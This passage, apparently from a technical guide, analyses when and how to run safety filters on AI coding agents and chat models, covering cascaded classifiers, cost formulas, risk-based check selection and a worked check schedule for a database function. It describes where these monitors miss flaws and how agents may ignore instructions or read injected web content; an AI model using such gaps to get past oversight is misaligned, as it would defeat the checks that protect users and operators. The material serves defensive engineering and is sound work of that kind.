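Checking everything at the boundary removes that limit. Suppose the developers push 1,000 of the 3,000 functions. About one pushed function every two days contains a password that the light filter missed. Running the expensive filter on all 1,000 adds $50 a day, and if it catches 95% of these passwords, each extra catch costs about $105. That is worthwhile if a leaked password costs $500, as in the earlier example. But this assumes that the expensive filter does as well on the items the light filter missed as on the ones it flagged, which may not be true.

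### PGuard and its second filter

*PGuard* reports figures for a cascade of this kind, in which the light filter is a probe that reads the generating model's hidden states. To save time, the probe can update its memory at every token but compute a score only at every tenth token, so at most nine more tokens are generated before a given token is covered by a score. With the best settings for each of three Qwen models, the probe reduced tokens generated per second by less than 3%. By comparison, running a second large model as a filter on all traffic raised the serving cost to as much as 2.7 times the original.

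When the probe flags a response, the cascade sends it to YuFeng-XGuard, an 8-billion-parameter filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The PGuard paper tests both filters on responses to jailbreak prompts and on Alpaca, a public set of mostly harmless instructions.

| Filter | Alpaca responses blocked | Precision on jailbreak responses | Recall on jailbreak responses |
|---|---|---|---|
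| PGuard | 0.215% | 95.0% | 86.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.144% | 90.5% | 86.4% |
| PGuard, then YuFeng-XGuard | 0.056% | 100% | 86.4% |

On Alpaca, the more compute-intensive filter checks only about one response in 465, and the cascade blocks fewer harmless responses than either filter alone.

According to the PGuard paper, the second filter can't raise recall because it sees only what the probe flags. That is true of any cascade, but in this test YuFeng-XGuard wouldn't have caught more even if it had read everything. Each filter alone caught 86.4% of the harmful responses, and so did the two together, so they must have caught the same ones. The percentages match 19 out of 22, which suggests that the test had only 22 harmful responses and that both filters missed the same three. A boundary check adds little if it tends to miss what the light filter misses, so a team should choose one that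 uses a different method or has more information.

The low escalation rate also depends on the traffic. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, versions of PGuard for two smaller models flagged between 4.4% and 5.4% of responses, roughly 30 times the rate on Alpaca. Some of the flagged responses may be harmful, although the team uses WildChat as a harmless test set. Either way, the second filter would have to process far more responses.

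### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that run alongside its Claude models. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both figures. They started with a single filter that reads the response together with the request while the model is writing. It was more accurate, but it cost about 50% more than the previous system. They then built a cascade with a light filter that costs about a third as much as the expensive one and escalates about 10% of traffic. Taking the cost of the expensive filter as 1, the formula gives

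$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43.$$

The light filter accounts for 77% of this total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Escalating half as much traffic would save only about 12%, and saving more requires a light filter that uses less compute. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single filter, but a factor of three in that reduction came from a newer, more efficient version of the heavier filter.

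In the final system, the team replaced the light filter with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run. This system uses one-fortieth of the compute that the single filter does. If the older system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one adds about 1%.

The new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, or one in 2,000. The first version's 0.38 points correspond to about one conversation in 260, but the two samples come from different times and the measurements differ slightly.

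### CodeShield

Both of these cascades look for harmful text, while *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes one that looks for insecure code. CodeShield is a static analyser for AI-generated code and part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source filters that Meta uses in its own products. A fast scan takes about 60 milliseconds, and code that looks suspicious goes on to a fuller analysis that takes about 300 milliseconds. If one piece of code in ten needs the fuller analysis, the average is about 90 milliseconds, which is short enough for a check after every edit.

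In the team's example, a developer asks an agent to filter users by email domain. The agent finds a popular online post with code that inserts user input directly into a database command, and copies the pattern. LlamaFirewall's filter for injected instructions doesn't flag the post, because it is bad advice rather than an attack. CodeShield then scans the agent's change and rejects it, and the agent revises the code until it passes.

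Chennabasappa and colleagues report a recall of 79% for CodeShield, so about one in five insecure pieces of code would pass, although they say that unsafe code "never lands" in this arrangement. CodeShield's precision is 96%, so developers would see few false alarms.

Recall can be much lower for complete applications. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) used BaxBench, a benchmark that tests generated applications by attacking them. Semgrep had flagged only 32.4% of the applications by one DeepSeek model that were successfully attacked. On another benchmark, 80% to 83% of the programs the analysis flagged were insecure, but so were 81% to 87% of all the programs, so a flag provided no useful information.

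*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that a language model was considerably better than two static analysis tools at detecting insecure code, including on 142 generated Python samples that people had labelled. Such a model is a natural choice for the expensive filter, but it should check every change at the merge. If a team ran it only on code that Semgrep had flagged, it would never check two thirds of the exploitable applications in the BaxBench test.

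### Light checks between full ones

An agent that works for hours between merges may need checks in the meantime, and the team has to decide how many light checks to run for each full one. Researchers have studied a similar problem in supercomputers, where a *silent error* corrupts data without stopping the program.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* describes a program that repeats a cycle of saves and verifications, with a verification immediately before the last save. That save is therefore always correct, and the program never has to go back further than the previous cycle. The best cycle has several saves and one verification if verifying takes longer than saving, and several verifications and one save if saving takes longer. A Git commit is quicker than a full check, so a coding agent should make several commits for each check. If the check fails, the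 agent searches back through the commits since the last one that passed.

Finding the best intervals for both saves and verifications is difficult. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) reports that no closed formula was known for them, although an algorithm could compute a schedule.

A light check differs from these verifications because it misses some flaws. The model from the section on how often to check can be extended to include it. Suppose a full check catches everything and costs $C$, while a light check costs $v$ and catches a share $p$ of flaws. With a full check every $T$ hours, a flaw waits $T/2$ on average. If the team adds one light check halfway through:

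1. Half of the flaws appear before the light check.
2. The light check catches a share $p$ of these, and each one is found $T/2$ hours sooner.
3. The average wait therefore falls to $\frac{T}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)$.

If the team then chooses the best $T$ for the new schedule, the total cost falls only if $(C+v)\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right) < C$, which is the same as

$$\frac{v}{C} < \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

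A light check that catches half of all flaws is worth adding if it uses less than a third of the resources the full check does. If it catches only 10% of flaws, it has to use less than about 5%.

Further light checks bring smaller gains, because they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the light check always catches a share $p$ of flaws and never catches the others. With $n$ evenly spaced light checks between full ones, the average wait is

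$$\frac{T}{2}\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{n+1}\right),$$

and the total cost is lowest when

$$n + 1 = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(C-v)}{(1-p)\,v}}.$$

In the earlier example, an agent introduced one flaw every 20 hours, and each undetected flaw did $20 of harm an hour. If a full check costs $2, and a light check costs $0.02 and catches 80% of flaws, the best schedule has 19 light checks for each full one.

| Schedule | Full check | Light check | Checks and harm, per hour |
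|---|---|---|---|
| Full checks only | Every 2 hours | – | $2.00 |
| Full and light checks | Every 4.5 hours | Every 13 minutes | $1.07 |

The light checks nearly halve the cost, but part of the saving comes from running full checks less often. Flaws that only the full check can find, such as the missing permission check in `find_employee`, now go undetected for an average of 2.2 hours instead of one. If these flaws do more harm than the others, the team should run full checks at shorter intervals than the formula gives. The formula covers only harm that grows steadily, so the push and the merge still need their own checks.

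### Choosing what to check by risk

A team can also run the more thorough check only where it expects problems. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents, to help them solve more tasks rather than to make their code safer. A small model scores each action before the agent takes it. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best one.

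Zou and colleagues tested this on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with the model MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent.

| Method | Steps with alternatives | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, judged by MiniMax-M2.7 itself | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, judged by an untrained small model | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
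| Selected steps, judged by the trained small model | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

Checking 3.4% of the steps worked at least as well as checking all of them and cost much less. But the improvement over no checks is only 1.7 percentage points, and results varied by about one point between runs. A second model improved by a similar amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The relative costs also exclude the small model, which has to score every planned action.

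An earlier trial by the same team is closer to checkpoint validation. The agent compared alternatives only at *closeout* steps, when it was finishing its work, and these made up 4% of steps. It solved 76.6% of the tasks at 1.29 times the cost, versus 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost when it compared alternatives at every step. Comparing them at fixed intervals helped less, so the choice of steps mattered.

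The result doesn't transfer directly to safety. An agent can often correct the worse action it takes when SWE-Verifier wrongly skips a step, but a push that a safety filter wrongly skips may expose a password. Selection is therefore better for placing extra checks than for deciding which pushes to check at all.

The selection also needs a good signal. Under the keyword rules in the AWS article that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, `find_employee` gets only the light check once the password is in another file. If its database library named the query operation `execute`, as many do, the function would get the full guardrail because `execute` contains the high-risk word "exec". A harmless function that mentions "retrieval" would also get the full guardrail because "retrieval" contains "eval".

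The sample can also underrate risk. If the lookup is part of a web page's code and the file contains the word "render", the sample classes it as low-risk and doesn't check it until the commit. A more cautious version would use keywords only to add checks. It would also consider what the code can access, so that anything that reads the staff database gets the full check whatever keywords it contains.

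Risk also depends on where the filter is placed. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, compared filters on chat requests, on the model's replies and on both. They used 1,250 human-written and human-labelled conversations, many with harmful requests. Without a filter, the model gave 46 harmful replies. In the table, a "useful" result is a harmless, relevant reply that the user receives.

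| Filter on | Harmful replies shown | Useful results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 94.0% |
| Replies | 30 | 85.7% |
| Requests | 16 | 47.8% |
| Requests and replies | 12 | 45.8% |

Hu and colleagues used the same filter on requests and replies. Adding the request check stopped 18 of the 30 harmful replies that the reply check missed, because the filter made different mistakes on different text. PGuard and YuFeng-XGuard checked the same replies as each other and missed the same harmful ones.

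The share of useful results fell so far because the request filter also blocked many requests that the model would have handled safely. Usefulness fell less on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot prompts with fewer harmful ones, from 92.6% with only the reply filter to 83.2% with both filters.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the operator first set a limit on how often users may see harmful replies, then choose the most useful arrangement that stays within it. On their 1,250 conversations, the reply filter is best if the limit is 2.4% or higher. Only the two filters together meet a limit of 1%, and no arrangement meets a limit below 0.96%.

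When the team had a small model rewrite flagged replies and then checked them again, the share of useful results rose from 85.7% to 95.0%. The user still saw the same 30 harmful replies because the filter had never flagged them. In a few cases involving self-harm, the rewritten reply left out information about where to get help.

Hu and colleagues also warn that a check on an agent's reply may come after the agent has already used its tools.

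### A schedule for `find_employee`

Suppose a coding agent writes `find_employee` in a company's private repository and can run commands. The team could use the following schedule.

| Point | What runs | If it finds a problem | Reason to check here |
|---|---|---|---|
| During generation | A light filter on every token, and an expensive filter on what it flags | The agent rewrites the line | The check is cheap, and no other code depends on the line yet |
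| Save | A secret scanner and a linter on the whole file | The agent gets a report | The file is complete, and a mistake has done little harm so far |
| Before execution | A check on every command and new package | The command doesn't run | The first run can leak data or install malware |
| Push | A secret scan of every commit in the push | The server rejects the push | Nobody can take back copies of a password |
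| Merge | Tests, static analysis, a model as judge and a human reviewer | The change stays out of the main branch | The whole repository is available |
| After deployment | An access test, log monitoring and new secret scans | The team disables the function or replaces the password | The real server may differ from the test server |

During generation, the light filter can flag the quoted text after `password=`. The heavier filter then processes the rest of the line, classifies the text as a real password or a placeholder, and directs the agent to fetch the password from a protected store. The light filter also checks for malicious code, because someone who wants malware may never save or push it to the company's repository. If a developer is watching the output, the assistant holds back each line until the light filter has checked it. Nothing at this point can detect whether the permission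 check is missing.

The scan at save uses a different method from the filter during generation, so it may catch passwords that the filter missed. It doesn't block the save, because the agent may be halfway through a change to several files.

The team needs a gate before execution that the agent can't skip. *GenAI-based development platform* (2026) describes four safeguards for coding agents: a checklist before each commit, a Git hook, automated jobs on GitHub and automated reviews of pull requests. The checklist works only if the agent follows its instructions, so it's a poor way to control dangerous commands. A gate in the tool that runs commands applies even if the agent ignores its instructions. This gate allows only packages from an approved list, and the sandbox connects `find_employee` to a database of invented employees.

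The team also has to check what the tools return. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* adds three checkpoints around an agent's tool calls, because a filter on the model alone doesn't cover the data exchanged with tools and other systems. If the agent fetches a web page for advice on database code, a filter should check it for injected instructions before the model reads it.

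At the push, the scan covers every commit, and a scan that fails to finish blocks the push. The team needs its own rule for quoted passwords, since GitHub's push protection probably wouldn't recognise `tiger-42`. That rule will also flag invented passwords in test files, so developers must be able to approve individual findings. On its security blog, AWS recommends running agents in a sandbox that can't push directly to protected branches, so their code has to go through a pull request.

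At the merge, the change gets the full check even if no earlier filter flagged anything. The judge model receives the function, the code that calls it and the web server's configuration. It is told to find the line that verifies whether the user may see the requested record, and to report if there isn't one. A person who knows the company's rules must also approve the change, because it gives access to employee records. The team can review changes to page layouts less, which leaves reviewers more time for changes like this one.

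After deployment, an automatic test logs in as an ordinary employee and requests a colleague's record, which the server should refuse. The team can run the same test before deployment, but the real server's configuration may be different or may change later. The team also logs each call to `find_employee` and sends an alert if one account looks up an unusual number of people. When the secret scanner gets new patterns, it scans the repository's history again. If it finds `tiger-42` there, the team replaces the password and checks the database's logs for anyone who has used it.
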